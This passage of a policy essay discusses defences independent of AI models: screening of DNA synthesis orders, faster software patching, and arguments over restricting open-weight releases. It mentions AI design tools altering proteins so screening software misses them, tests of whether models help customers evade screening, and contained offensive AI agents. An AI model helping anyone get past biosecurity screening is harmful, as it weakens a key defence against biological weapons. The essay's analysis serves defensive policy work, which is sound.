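### Checking orders for DNA

Someone with good instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials. Many companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. A careful supplier compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to order it. These checks work the same way whether the customer got help from Claude, a downloaded model or a textbook.

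In the earlier example with two equally good models, a safeguard on one prevented none of the 30 successful attacks. Suppose all 30 depended on ordering DNA, and suppliers together would stop 80% of such orders. Only six attacks would then succeed, whichever model the attackers used.

But a refused customer can try another supplier. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has estimated that its members, who promise to screen their orders, make up about 80% of the market. If four in five suppliers screened perfectly, a customer who tried three at random would have about a 49% chance of finding one that didn't screen. Real screening is far from perfect. In an experiment published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the fragments.

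In 2024 the White House published a framework under which researchers with federal funding would buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but it doesn't cover customers who spend their own money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline, and there was still no replacement at the start of 2026.

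The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also proposed helping suppliers share information about suspicious customers, so that someone refused by one supplier would find it harder to deceive the next. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would make screening a legal duty for suppliers, whoever the customer is. The European Commission had proposed a similar duty in December 2025. A legal duty is much more suitable than a condition on research grants, because a malicious customer is unlikely to buy with a grant. But it would have to cover the machines that let laboratories make their own DNA, and customers could still order from suppliers in countries without such a law.

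AI may also make screening less reliable. In 2025, researchers led by a team at Microsoft reported that AI design tools could alter dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the altered versions most likely to work. Reflection AI now tests whether its models can help a customer get past screening. A model that is good at this would weaken one of the few defences that don't depend on the model, so developers should test for this ability before publishing any weights.

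### Fixing software faster

Attackers can't exploit a software flaw that has been fixed, whichever model they use. OpenAI turned its Daybreak programme towards repairs in June 2026 because defenders now find flaws faster than software makers can fix them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*.

Some of this work is now largely automatic. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reports that Codex Security, a tool that scans code, has contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for critical and high-severity flaws. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes the company's "Defense Factory", a system that continuously searches OpenAI's software for flaws, confirms that they are real and repairs them. Google and the internet company Cloudflare are exploring the same approach.

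But writing the fix is only part of the delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fix takes 40 days to write and test, 20 days for a project's volunteers to review, and 60 days to reach most users. The total is 120 days, about as long as the shortest estimates of the lag. If AI cuts the first step to two days, the total is still 82. Projects would need more reviewers, and organisations would need to install updates sooner, to shorten it much further.

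Defenders also have to protect many targets, while an attacker can choose the weakest. Zhuo and colleagues point out that AI makes it cheap to attack thousands of systems and profit from a few successes. An attacker who tries 10,000 systems and breaks into one in a thousand gets ten victims. If patching closes nine-tenths of those openings, he gets one. The public is much better off, but he may respond by attacking more systems.

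One proposal is for defenders to build AI agents that are good at attacking, use them only in closed and audited test networks, and pass on what they learn to agents that can only defend. This would help defenders predict attacks instead of waiting for them. However, a leaked attack agent would be very useful to criminals, and unauthorised users have reportedly already gained access to models in Anthropic's restricted scheme.

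### Should dangerous models stay closed?

Some people want to restrict certain releases because nobody can take a model's weights back once they are published. Özcan and colleagues argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, because the evidence might arrive only after a dangerous model is widespread. They would still let developers publish open-weight models when the risks are manageable.

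Gomes replies that restrictions may move the risk somewhere less visible. People who can't get a model legitimately may turn to smuggled chips, unofficial copies or unsupervised providers. Restrictions would also leave poorer countries dependent on a few foreign companies. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. For many other countries, a downloaded model is the main way to have AI they control.

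Trusted access can give defenders such as hospitals a better model than they could download, but only if a company approves them. Axios lists OpenAI's partners as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions, which leaves out most of the world. In its action plan, OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and limiting hacking abilities to a few selected organisations.

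Gomes's evidence for displacement is mostly about chips and ordinary users. For example, 69% of organisations in one survey knew or suspected that their employees were using forbidden AI tools. Employees have different aims from terrorists, and the survey doesn't show that withholding a dangerous model would fail to delay a terrorist. Gomes would prefer chips that can verify what they are running over limits on models. Such chips might eventually allow open release with some supervision, but the chips already in use don't have this feature, and governments could use it to spy on their citizens.

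Others would put most of the effort into defences. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call society's resilience the most neglected protection against AI's risks. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor used fraudulent email as an example. A model that writes a persuasive message has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can check the sender and block the message, regardless of which person or model wrote it. They also worried that attempts to stop AI from spreading would concentrate it in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone.

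All three positions depend on assumptions about the lag and about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a powerful model.

| Position | What must be true of the lag | What must be true of attack and defence |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the most dangerous releases | Withholding a model delays attackers by a useful amount, because no equal appears elsewhere soon | Attackers would gain more from the download than defenders, or defenders can get the model another way |
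| Avoid restrictions | Someone else will soon publish an equal, so the delay is short | Defenders without approved access lose more than attackers do |
| Put resilience first | Defences can spread before the ability does, or soon afterwards | Better defences can keep the damage tolerable even when attackers have the same models |

For hacking, recent experience favours the view of the lag in the second row. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, writes that the company gave only trusted defenders access to its models' hacking abilities, and that various other companies have since released open-weight models with such abilities. A ban on one developer's release would have made little difference. But a short lag doesn't show that defenders benefit more than attackers when everyone has the model, especially while most of the flaws defenders find remain unfixed.

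This is also a difficulty for Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, because if organisations change slowly, they will be slow to install updates and replace old systems. Criminal groups are organisations too, but Papadatos argued that they tend to adapt faster than hospitals. The slower defenders are, the more valuable each month of delaying attackers becomes, so restrictions can still be useful even if resilience comes first.

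The case for withholding capabilities is stronger in biology. Leaving dangerous virology out of an open-weight model inconveniences fewer people than making it bad at programming, and vaccines take longer to develop than software updates. A developer can also withhold the knowledge and still publish the model, which avoids much of the harm that Gomes describes. Filtering out this knowledge helps only to the extent that the new model would otherwise know more than the ones already online. DNA screening would still help even if every attempt to limit the models failed.
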